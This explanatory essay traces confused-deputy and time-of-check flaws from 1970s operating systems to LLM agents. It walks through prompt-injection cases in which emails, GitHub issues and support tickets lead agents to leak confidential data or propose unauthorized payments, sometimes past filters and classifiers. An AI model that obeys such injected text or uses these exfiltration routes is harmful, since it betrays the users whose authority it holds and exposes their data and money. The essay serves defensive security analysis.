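# Confused deputy and time-of-check problems in LLM agent tool chains

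## How computers check authority, and two ways the check fails

The confused deputy and the time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw are two old faults in how computers control access. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone induces to use its authority for a party that lacks it. A TOCTOU flaw arises when a program checks a fact and then relies on it after it has changed. Programmers encountered both on the shared computers of the 1970s. Both matter again because AI agents act in mail accounts, code repositories and payment systems that belong to somebody else. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that carries out the actions the model proposes.

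Authority here means what a principal is able and permitted to make happen, directly or through others. A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority one can grant, limit and trace.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but no system on the market could reliably keep them apart. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported what a panel of specialists thought the Air Force should build. The panel assumed that attackers would already have legitimate accounts and could write programs, so checking users' identities at login does little to stop them. The system has to confine each program to the files, devices and other programs that an outside authority has permitted for the user on whose behalf it runs.

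A reference monitor decides whether to allow each access. We can picture its rules as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might touch, where each cell lists the kinds of access allowed. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor and that the system invoke it on every access. He also required that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works.

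The second requirement means that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it too must resist tampering and be small enough to test. Anderson's example was the Honeywell HIS 635, whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own region of memory. To read or write a file, though, the program had to call the supervisor, the core of the operating system, which acted as an extension of the user but ran mostly with the memory check switched off. The supervisor could not qualify as the monitor itself, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and penetration teams had already broken it. A privileged program acting for a less privileged user was therefore a known weakness in 1972.

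Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should also be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because remembered results have to be updated when someone's authority changes. A system is open to the confused deputy if it misidentifies the source of a request, and to TOCTOU if it trusts a remembered result.

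Another of the eight principles, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from mistakes, though it doesn't prevent them, and leaves fewer programs to audit when a privilege is misused. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of any of the eight principles as a warning that the design needs another look, but did not claim that following them makes a system secure.

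### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, in which a billing file was ruined. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described the incident in 1988, about eleven years after it happened.

Tymshare kept a FORTRAN compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also changed the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the language people used and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write files in the directory where it was stored. SYSX also held the company's billing information, in a file called BILL.

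A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the license, and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing information with debugging output.

Every component worked as designed. The system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX and correctly found that it could. The user did not have that permission, but the request contained no record that the user had supplied the file name.

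Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse any file name that points to another directory, but people have good reasons to send output to another directory. It could refuse only names in SYSX, but nobody had thought of the name SYSX when the programmer wrote that code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want the output there. It could refuse only BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

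Changing the operating system's general rules didn't solve the problem either. Each clause that let some category of program open files created security holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had been working. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

The part of Hardy's story that applies best to other systems is when the bug appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmer finished it. Nobody changed that code, but it became wrong when the staff gave the compiler an added privilege, its license. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

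According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the license and the rights of whoever ran it, and could not specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", so the compiler could explicitly use its invoker's authority to open the debugging file, and a request for BILL would fail as it should. This was enough for that case, but some applications soon needed more than two hats, separate mechanisms handled authority over things other than files, and the modifications spread across the system.

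Hardy's preferred remedy replaces file names with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The compiler starts with a capability for STAT, and the user who runs it supplies another for the debugging output file. The compiler writes statistics through the first and debugging output through the second, without needing to know either file's name. A user with no rights over BILL has no capability for it to give the compiler.

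Hardy's account warrants some caution. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed, and wrote it as senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system used capabilities throughout. Readers have only Hardy's word that capability systems were usually smaller than their rivals and performed excellently, but they can check each step of the argument about the compiler themselves.

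### Access lists and capabilities

Most systems record rights in an access control list: each object carries a list of the principals who may use it. On paper this looks like the same information in a different order. Drawn up as a table of the kind Anderson described, the rights at Tymshare come to this:

| | The user's output file | STAT | BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | write | none | none |
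| The compiler | write, while that user runs it | write | write |

An access control list stores a column of such a table, and a set of capabilities stores a row. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue that the two are not interchangeable, though many people have concluded that they are, because the table leaves out how a request is made. With access lists, the user sends the compiler a file name, which anyone can type, and the operating system then looks for a permission to open that file and finds one in the compiler's row. With capabilities, the user sends the name and the permission as a single thing, so the compiler always opens the debugging file with a permission that the user had.

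The license gave the compiler more authority than it needed, and least privilege would have protected the billing file. But in Miller and colleagues' version of the story, the compiler has a legitimate reason to write to BILL, so that right can't be taken away, and the same failure occurs. In a capability system, the compiler keeps one capability for billing, accepts another from the user for debugging, and uses each for its intended purpose.

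They call this problem ambient authority, meaning authority that applies automatically to whatever a program names, without the program specifying which permission it relies on. They compare it to a door that opens for anyone it recognises, whereas an ordinary lock requires the visitor to pick out a key. They admit that removing ambient authority is not quite enough. A program that tries every key until one works has the same problem as the compiler, and no security model stops people from writing bad programs.

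*ACLs Don't* (2009), from HP Laboratories, argues more broadly that access lists cannot produce correct decisions when more than two principals interact, because the information needed is lost as a message passes from one to the next. It attributes cross-site request forgery to the same error. In that attack, a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send another site a request that the site accepts as the visitor's own. "Cannot" may be a little strong, since Tymshare's hat-switching call did restore the missing information for one program. But it worked only where a programmer remembered to use it, which is a poor basis for security.

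The compiler example also illustrates delegation and attenuation. Delegation is passing authority to another principal. A Tymshare user who ran the compiler delegated all of their authority, because the compiler received every right its invoker had, and a hostile program in its place could have abused all of them. A user who passes a capability for one output file delegates only the authority over that file. Attenuation is passing on authority narrower than one's own, as this second user does.

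With an access list, the owner of a file can revoke a program's authority by deleting its entry. Capabilities can also be revoked, even though nobody can reach into another program and remove a reference it holds. Miller and colleagues describe a technique that dates back to 1974. The user gives the compiler a reference to a small forwarding object, which relays requests to the file, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarding off. Once the user turns it off, the compiler's reference and any copies it passed to other programs no longer give access to the file.

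Critics have also said that capabilities spread out of control. This is true of capabilities that are plain strings of bits with no further protection, because a program can copy such a string anywhere it can send data. Systems like KeyKOS keep capabilities separate from ordinary data, and a program can pass one only to a party that it already has a capability to reach. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, suggest judging any access control system partly by how well it distributes the rights that cooperation needs while limiting the spread of rights that would create vulnerabilities. A secret token that software can paste into any message does a poor job of limiting that spread.

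Ordinary operating systems have something close to a capability. When a Unix program opens a file, the system gives it a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. Another program can't use that descriptor unless the system passes the open file along. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, restate Hardy's remedy using file descriptors. A separate launcher with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler.

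### A check that goes stale

Some Unix programs have the same problem as the compiler. They run with the rights of their owner, no matter who starts them, and the owner is often "root", the account that can read and write every file. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a program that needs root's rights to put files in a printing queue. The program should print a file only if the user asking could read it anyway, but it can read every file itself, so it can become a confused deputy when a user asks it to print a file they aren't allowed to read.

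Unix added the `access` system call in 1979 to deal with this. Given a file's path name, `access` checks whether the person running the program has rights to that file. If so, the program calls `open` with the same path name. Borisov and colleagues write that this solves the confused deputy problem but introduces a new vulnerability. The result from `access` describes the file system at some moment in the recent past. By the time the program opens the file, the same path name may lead to a different, unchecked file, and `open` succeeds because the program runs as root, which may open anything.

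Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, trace the problem to path names. Each time a program uses a path name, Unix follows it from the beginning, directory by directory, so anyone who controls one of those directories can change which file the path leads to. A file descriptor refers directly to the file, and no other program can redirect it. A program that both checks and uses a file by path name therefore leaves a gap in which the path can be redirected, and it can avoid this by using a descriptor for both steps.

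A gap in the code is only half of an exploitable flaw. The other half is an environment in which somebody untrusted can change what the name refers to while the gap lasts. Bishop and Dilger write *w*(*I*, *x*) for the statement that an untrusted user can alter what *x* refers to during the interval *I*. For a path made up of directories *d*₁ to *d*ₙ and a file *f*,

*w*(*I*, *d*₁/…/*d*ₙ/*f*) = *w*(*I*, *d*₁) or … or *w*(*I*, *d*ₙ) or *w*(*I*, *f*).

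One weak directory anywhere along the path is enough to make a program exploitable. Identical code can therefore be safe on one machine and exploitable on another, so a reviewer has to check the machine's directories as well as the source code. A simple tool that Bishop and Dilger wrote flagged 24 possible gaps in one version of the mail program sendmail, and a person then had to work out which of them mattered. According to Borisov and colleagues, a later project that checked an entire Red Hat Linux release found 41 bugs of this kind.

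In *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Dean and Hu (2004) proved that a program cannot be certain of preventing the attack by checking again after opening the file, or by checking several times. Their theorem assumes that the program can test the user's rights only by path name, that no call both tests the rights and returns a fixed reference to the file, and that the attacker can win any race. Under those assumptions, the attacker can direct every check to a permitted file and every other operation to a single forbidden file. The program's observations are then consistent, so comparing them cannot reveal the switch.

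Dean and Hu then settled for making the attack improbable. Their program repeats the check and the opening *k* more times and confirms that it got the same file each time, so the attacker has to win 2*k* + 1 races in a row. If the races are independent and the attacker wins each with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability of about *p*^(2*k*+1). In early measurements on a 500 MHz machine running FreeBSD, a version of Unix, the attack on the unrepeated sequence worked 14 times in a million attempts. With *k* = 7, a setting they suggested, the estimated chance of success fell below 10⁻¹⁵.

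A year later Borisov and colleagues beat that setting in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 of 100 on Linux and 100 of 100 on Solaris. They also broke a randomised version with *k* = 100 in at least 19 per cent of trials. Dean and Hu's arithmetic was correct, but they had treated the timing as chance, and the attacker could influence it considerably. Anyone who defends a gap between check and use by saying that it is very short also treats the timing as chance.

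Two fixes do work, and each breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. The first is to make check and use a single indivisible step. Dean and Hu describe an option for `open` that would have the system apply the rights of the person running the program in the same call that opens the file, so nothing could change between the check and the use. The second is to obtain a stable reference and use only that from then on. In the version that works on existing systems, the privileged program starts a helper process, which permanently gives up its extra rights, opens the file as the ordinary user, and passes back the open descriptor. This also prevents the confused deputy problem, because the helper opens the file with the user's authority. It is slower, though. On the Linux machine that Borisov and colleagues used, it took 135 microseconds, compared with 3 for the unsafe pair of calls.

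A stable reference guarantees only that the program keeps using the same file. As Bishop and Dilger point out, someone may still change the file's contents, and a program that relies on an earlier read will then be wrong about them. The user's rights may also change. Unix checks permission when a program opens a file, so the file descriptor keeps working after the owner withdraws access. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized this problem in 1975 and found both solutions unattractive, because letting the user finish may expose sensitive data and cutting off access immediately may ruin work in progress.

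### Agents, tool calls and injected text

An agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it in a loop. In each round, the software sends the model text containing the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results so far. If the model's reply includes a tool call, a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, the software executes the call and adds the result to the text for the next round. The loop usually ends when the model replies without calling a tool. The model only produces text. The software holds the login tokens, file permissions and network access, and in the simplest arrangement it uses them for any call the model proposes.

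Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A separate program, the MCP server, lists the tools it offers and the arguments they take. The agent's software gives this list to the model and sends the model's calls to the server. The server may act with the user's credentials or its own, so a single request can pass through several programs that hold different authority.

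*Security Like It's 1977*, a blog post by the security company Semgrep, says that on a personal computer, "an application you run can do anything you can do", usually by default. Hardy's run command worked the same way. The post recommends capabilities and says that they leave no confused deputies, a stronger claim than Miller and colleagues made even for conventional programs.

Agents add the problem of indirect prompt injection, in which someone places text in content that an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result, and the model treats it as an instruction. The model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as parts of one text and has no reliable way to keep them apart. At Tymshare the user could influence only one argument, the name of the output file, whereas the writer of an injected instruction may influence which tool the agent calls, with what arguments,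 and what it does next. It is much less clear that Hardy's remedy works for an agent than for a compiler, because something the agent reads can lead it to pick the wrong capability.

Suppose an office manager has an agent that reads mail and pays invoices, and text in a stranger's email leads the agent to pay the stranger. The agent has used the manager's authority on behalf of someone who had none, which makes it a confused deputy even if nothing else changed along the way. Suppose instead that the manager approves a payment to a real supplier, and someone alters the supplier's account number in a shared record before the agent sends the money. The agent acts for the right person and on a genuine approval, but the account number is no longer the one the approval relied on. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, and for agents the gap between check and use can span many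 steps and several systems. Rechecking the manager's right to make payments just before the transfer would not stop the stranger's attack, because the manager has that right the whole time. Even a perfect record of whose authority the agent was using would not reveal the changed account number.

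## Why a tool-using agent becomes a confused deputy

By itself, the stranger's email can only influence what the model writes. Several other programs have to act on that text before any money leaves the office manager's account, and any of them could block the payment.

### From the model's output to the payment

Suppose the model proposes the payment, giving an account number and an amount. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, the agent's software passes these arguments to the code for the payment tool. That code may contact a separate tool server, which logs in to the payment service with a stored token, and the service makes the transfer.

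Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, identify six places along this route where a check could sit:

| Position of the check | Information available there | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments | The state of the account, and calls that reach the tool by another route |
| In the software that runs the loop | The task, earlier steps and calls by other agents under its control | Anything outside that one framework |
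| In the code that wraps the tool | Tool name and arguments | Side effects hidden inside the tool |
| At the tool server, or a gateway in front of it | The operation, the object and the contents of the token | The user's task, and whether a stranger's text prompted the call |
| At the operating system's boundary | Files, network connections and processes | What the action means to the application |
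| In the payment service | The resource and the operation | Often, everyone except the holder of the credential |

Checks close to the model can use more information about the task, but checks close to the resource are harder to bypass. In the case of the stranger's invoice, the payment service receives a valid token, a real account number and an amount the manager can afford, so it has no grounds to reject the payment. The software running the loop still has the email and the manager's original instruction, but a check there achieves little if another program can call the payment tool directly. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks.

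They leave the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, off the list. Instructions and safety training make a model less likely to propose a forbidden call, but they don't guarantee that it won't, and they leave no record of a decision to audit later.

Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers. The developer's application usually receives the call and its result together, too late to check the call and refuse it.

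### The salary database

The term "confused deputy" covers two different failures. In the first, a user asks an agent with more rights to do something the user is not allowed to do. In the second, the user has all the rights involved, and an outsider exploits them by writing text that the agent reads. The stranger's invoice is an example of the second.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal condition for the over-privileged agent. Let *R* be the set of permissions, so that (*a*, *b*) ∈ *R* means that *a* may access *b*. When the agent accesses a target for a logged-in user, it is a confused deputy if

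(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*,

and the agent acts with its own permission where it should have used the user's.

In their example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the human resources database, but the agent does because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, the database checks only the agent's permission and returns the salaries. Better authentication would not help, since the employee is who they claim to be. Nor would a filter for injected text, since the employee typed the request openly. The request could have been refused by checking *R*, which has no entry that lets this employee read the database, but no such check was made.

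The user may also be another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission sending a request to one that has it, and notes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

The definition fails without the clause about whose permission the agent *should* use. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) instead relies on causation: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. This fits the ruined billing file at Tymshare, but it also fits the compiler's ordinary recording of statistics, which the staff wanted. The user had no right to write to STAT, the compiler did, and the compiler wrote to STAT because the user ran it.

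The same goes for agents. A company might let its agent tell any employee the average salary, which requires the agent to read rows that the employee isn't allowed to read. Both halves of the formula hold, but nothing has gone wrong. Somebody therefore has to decide which jobs the agent does on its own authority and which it does on the user's, because the permission table doesn't specify this.

### The stranger's invoice

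Siu and colleagues' condition does not cover the office manager's agent. The manager may make payments, so (user, target) ∈ *R*, and the first half of the condition is false. Substituting the stranger for the user would make that half true, but the stranger never logged in or asked for anything as a user. To make the substitution, a system would first have to determine that the stranger's email caused the payment.

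Siu and colleagues treat this attack separately, as indirect prompt injection. Their definition requires that the agent followed at least one instruction from an unauthenticated source and that the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. The second condition is necessary because people often want an agent to follow a stranger's instructions. For example, someone who tells a cooking assistant to use a recipe from a website wants it to accept the website's oven temperature.

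A system can answer the salary question by looking up a permission, but to answer the invoice question it must know which pieces of text worked as instructions, where each came from, and whether the payment serves the manager's purpose. Siu and colleagues define ideal functions that would return these answers, and say that real systems can only approximate them.

Their general definition of a secure action also has a gap. It requires that the action serve the user's objective, and also that either every source behind the action be authenticated or the action serve the user's objective. Any action that meets the first requirement also meets the second, so the second adds nothing. In one of their examples, a recipe website tells the cooking assistant which of the user's saved payment methods to use. They count this as a violation even though the purchase serves the task, but their definition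 would allow it. The gap matters because a harmful payment can look very much like a wanted one. The manager wants invoices paid, and the harm may lie entirely in one account number.

Other researchers use the term differently. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) define a confused deputy as an agent with legitimate authority that is manipulated by injected content into serving an attacker. This definition covers the invoice case but not the salary case. *Silent Egress* (2026) observes that the deputy in older examples is unsure which principal it is serving, whereas an LLM agent is unsure what its principal intended. A product advertised as preventing confused deputy attacks may therefore prevent only one of the two cases.

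In a demonstration, researchers at the security company Quarkslab built a mock medical assistant with a tool that fetched a patient's history by patient number. They logged in as one patient, asked for another patient's history, and got it. They then added a sentence to the system prompt restricting the assistant to the logged-in patient. This stopped the direct request, but when they sent the assistant a document containing hidden instructions, it still returned the other patient's record.

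The repair that worked changed the tool. The tool now checked the requested number against the login session or, in a shorter version, took the number from the session so that the model could not choose it. The hidden instructions then failed even with the original, weaker prompt.

Although the researchers used an injection, this was the same as the salary case, because the user had no right to the record. If an honest patient's assistant instead read a stranger's document that led it to send out the patient's own record, the session check would pass, because the patient is allowed to read that record.

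### What changed since Hardy's compiler

Surapani and colleagues list three differences between an agent and the deputy in an operating system. The agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Its authority comes from a chain of people, companies and programs. The attacker's request arrives as content inside a document or a tool's output, whereas Hardy's compiler received it as an explicit argument. The chain of authority seems the least novel difference, since Hardy's compiler already had authority from two sources, but the other two change what a repair can achieve.

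Separate parts of the compiler's code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so its programmers could use hat-switching or capabilities to give each part the right authority.

An agent has no such separate places in its code. Siu and colleagues write its next action as

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ),

which means that the software samples the action *a*ₜ from the model *f*, given the user's prompt *p*, the record of earlier actions and results *Tr*ₜ₋₁, and the agent's stored memory *M*ₜ. The stranger's email sits in *Tr*ₜ₋₁. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure to keep instructions apart from such content "instruction boundary collapse". Because of it, the stranger's text can also influence whose authority the agent uses.

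In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately. A language model has no equivalent separation because it only predicts the next piece of text. David C therefore concludes that developers can reduce the risk but not remove it, and recommends using safeguards that don't rely on a model to limit what the system can do.

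Nobody knows how to guarantee that the model will ignore a stranger's instructions, but this may be less hopeless than it sounds. An ordinary comparison in Quarkslab's tool fixed the patient-record problem, although the model was as easy to fool as before.

David C quotes a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. This would make the invoice case like the salary case, because an agent reading a stranger's email would have only the stranger's rights, and a normal permission check would stop the payment. But the agent could then no longer do what the office manager wanted, which was to read invoices from outsiders and pay them.

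An agent may also resist an injected instruction on one run and follow it on the next. Given the same file name and permissions, the compiler would overwrite BILL every time, so one test would have revealed the problem. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, an LLM evaluator judged an average of 19.6 per cent of attacked runs compromised, and a simpler rule-based count gave 15.4 per cent. If an attack works one time in five and ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, but an attacker who can reword the message between tries might do better.

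Users may not notice the attack, either. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as legitimate prerequisites of the task and carried them out along with the requested work. It completed the user's task in 94.3 per cent of attacked runs. No model refused outright in more than 1 per cent of attacked runs.

### Tool exposure and per-call authorization

Developers commonly limit an agent through tool exposure, the decision about which tools a model may call. An agent that only summarises mail doesn't need a payment tool, and removing it prevents the stranger's payment. The office manager's agent does need the tool, so whether a payment should go through depends on the account number and the amount. Per-call authorization is a decision on one concrete tool call, with its argument values, made outside the model before the call runs. Checking the format of the arguments isn't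 enough, because the stranger's account number has the same format as a supplier's.

A June 2026 audit examined whether popular software for building agents makes this second decision by authorizing each call the model proposes, with its actual argument values, before executing it. The audit covered LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. It used fixed versions of the public source code so that others can inspect the same lines. By default, all three controlled which tools were exposed to the model, but none had a check on argument values that would block a call unless a rule allowed it.

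The auditor also ran an unauthorized payout through LangChain's normal execution path to a mock payment service, and the call went through. A companion test did the same for LlamaIndex. The audit did not cover the internals of Stripe's remote tool server. The auditor describes the findings as weak defaults and does not allege a specific vulnerability in any of the products.

Dantuluri and Sundi independently reached a similar result. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent instead of a model, so that the test would measure the framework and not the model's resistance, and LangGraph executed the agent's out-of-scope calls. They also inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and found no built-in authorization in either framework. They work for a company that sells a product for this problem, and the June auditor was also proposing a remedy, so both have a stake in the finding. But their claims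 are about what open-source code does by default, which anyone can check.

The frameworks' developers can reasonably reply, as Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge, that none of these frameworks claims to be an authorization system. Developers who use them can also add the missing check. LangChain's *Human in the loop* documents an optional component that pauses chosen tool calls until a person approves them, and since version 1.3.3 a developer can make the pause depend on the argument values. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a gateway that intercepts an agent's tool requests and checks each one against written policies, outside the agent's code.

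So the audit's finding concerns defaults, not what the tools can do. Defaults matter a good deal because an optional check, like Tymshare's hat-switching call, protects only the programs whose developers remember to use it. In November 2026, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still described framework defaults as lagging behind, but it cites the June audit for this and adds no new measurement.

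The June work also tested how often 27 models proposed an unauthorized action after reading injected text. The mean rate was 0.603 for cost-optimised models, which are inexpensive and suited to high volumes of work, and 0.189 for flagship models. These rates don't measure breaches, because a proposed payment does no harm until software executes it. Whether that happens depends on the checks that the audit found missing by default. The comparison suggests that a business that switches to a cheaper model without changing the rest of its system may be relying more heavily on those checks.

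### ScopeGate

The auditor's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and puts each call through five stages. Suppose an agent handles payouts for a merchant, and the operator has verified one destination, the merchant's own account. Injected text that looks like a routine finance update leads the model to propose a payout to a different account.

The first stage, scope, checks whether the agent may use this tool for this kind of work. A payout agent may make payouts, so the call passes. The second stage, authorization, compares the destination with the list of verified accounts. The new account isn't on the list, so ScopeGate refuses the call.

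The remaining stages check calls that get past this point. A money ceiling limits the amount and rejects any value that isn't a number, which might otherwise pass a simple comparison. The idempotency stage requires an identifier that marks repeated requests as the same request, so a retry doesn't pay twice. Finally, default deny refuses anything that no rule explicitly allows.

ScopeGate is attractive for the invoice case because none of its five stages involves finding out who wrote the text that led to the call. Siu and colleagues' definition requires tracing an action back to the instruction that caused it. ScopeGate avoids that problem because it checks only whether the operator permits this payment to this account.

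In the author's tests, none of 48 prepared attempts to bypass ScopeGate succeeded, including those with altered tool names, values of the wrong type and missing identifiers. In a separate run, another model, GLM-5.2, made 40 attempts to get past the gate and could adapt as it went. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused all of them. Nine of the other attempts were malformed and two were harmless. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a test for false denials. In a payment scenario in Spanish, Latam-GPT, a Latin American adaptation of Meta's Llama 3.1, proposed the unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and the gate stopped each one.

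The main caution is that one person wrote the gate, the attacks and the legitimate calls. The author presents the zeros as results for these tests and this attacker's budget, not as proof that no bypass exists. The false-denial figure is especially weak because it rests on only ten legitimate calls. Even if those calls were a fair sample, zero refusals would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of about one in four, which would make the gate useless for a business's payments.

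A deeper limitation, which larger tests wouldn't remove, is that the operator has to know the legitimate values in advance. This is easy for a merchant that always sends payouts to one account, but the office manager receives invoices from new suppliers, and a fixed list would block a genuine first invoice as well as the stranger's. Someone then has to add accounts to the list, and a fraudster can target that person or process. A verified account also doesn't guarantee a proper payment. If a supplier already on the list wrote the injected text, a payment that the manager never wanted could pass all five stages, provided it stayed under the ceiling.

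*ToolFence* (2026) describes a less rigid arrangement, in which a policy written for the task can require an argument to match a particular field in the result of an earlier tool call. For example, the account number in a payment might have to match the one the agent has just retrieved from the company's supplier register, so nobody needs to list every account beforehand. This helps only if the stranger can't write to the source of that field. If the policy uses the invoice email as the source, the stranger supplies both the account number and the request to pay it, so the payment passes the check.

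## Public cases of agents misusing the authority they held

Researchers have carried out attacks much like the invented example of the stranger's invoice on products that companies already use. Most of the published cases involve data leaks rather than payments. The agent misuses the rights of either its user or the company that runs it.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers that works with the authority of the employee using it. When the employee asks a question, it searches their mailbox, files and chat history and gives the model whatever seems relevant.

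Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the security company Aim Labs exploited this. When the employee asked Copilot about a subject related to an outsider's email, the search gave the model both the email and confidential material. Text in the email led the model to put some of that material into an image address in its answer, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee never had to open the email or click a link.

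The browser, rather than a tool call, sent the data out, so a gate between the model and its tools, such as ScopeGate, would have checked only a legitimate search.

EchoLeak got past several defences Microsoft already had, including a classifier meant to catch injected instructions and a filter that removed links to outside sites. Nothing checked whether text from outside the company controlled what Copilot did with material from inside it. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a Unix program running with its owner's rights to fetch things for it. The comparison is good, but the Unix fix, a helper process that opens the file as the ordinary user, would change nothing here because Copilot was already acting as the ordinary user.

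Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished patching it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none".

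On 3 December 2026 the same team, by then part of the security company Cato, disclosed three more zero-click leaks in Copilot under the name ReLeak. Each again began with an unopened email, and the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) adds that a documented block on outgoing traffic failed. Microsoft fixed all three leaks between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Microsoft had closed the route EchoLeak used to send data out, but Copilot still read strangers' emails alongside confidential files, which is much of what employees want it for.

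### The GitHub server

GitHub stores software projects in public and private repositories. Its MCP server lets an agent act in a user's account with that user's authority, so the agent may be able to read private repositories as well as public ones.

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) demonstrates an attack through a GitHub issue, a bug report or request that anyone can file on a public repository. The user asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, one of which contained an outsider's instructions. The agent used its GitHub tools to read private repositories and then open a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public one. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move abroad. The attack did not require a malicious tool, unlike attacks that rely on poisoned tool descriptions.

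The user was entitled to read the private repositories and to open pull requests in the public one, so each call would have passed its own permission check, but nothing checked the combination. Invariant's proposed rule compares each pair of calls in a session and refuses the later one if it concerns a different repository. The rule would have stopped this leak, but it would also stop an agent from copying a fix between two of the user's own projects. Applying it also requires software to keep a record of earlier calls. Invariant sells a product that enforces such rules.

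Invariant considers this a problem with the agent system as a whole, which GitHub cannot fix by patching its server. GitHub (2025) added a partial safeguard that August, when its server began scanning tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks one damaging kind of leak, but the scan would probably have missed the salary and emigration plans that Invariant's agent disclosed, because they don't look like access tokens. Invariant used demonstration repositories and reported no real victims.

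### The Supabase server

Supabase provides databases for applications, and its MCP server lets a developer's agent query them. Row-level security lets a database owner specify which rows each user may see. Researchers at General Analysis built a scenario in which a developer's coding agent connected to the database through a role exempt from those rules. The agent therefore had the operator's authority, which was far wider than any customer's.

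The outside content was a support ticket. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes how a developer asked the agent to list the latest tickets, and the agent read customers' messages while holding the exempt role. A message could therefore lead it to read private tables. The agent used the same database connection to write their contents into the ticket, where the customer who sent it could read them.

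Supabase disputes that its server bypasses row-level security, because the database still enforces the rules, but it accepts that the server held a higher privilege in this case. The database did apply its rules correctly, and those rules exempted the role the agent was using. Tymshare's operating system had also applied its rules correctly when it found the compiler's license. Nobody checked whether a customer's message should be able to trigger actions under a role that no customer held.

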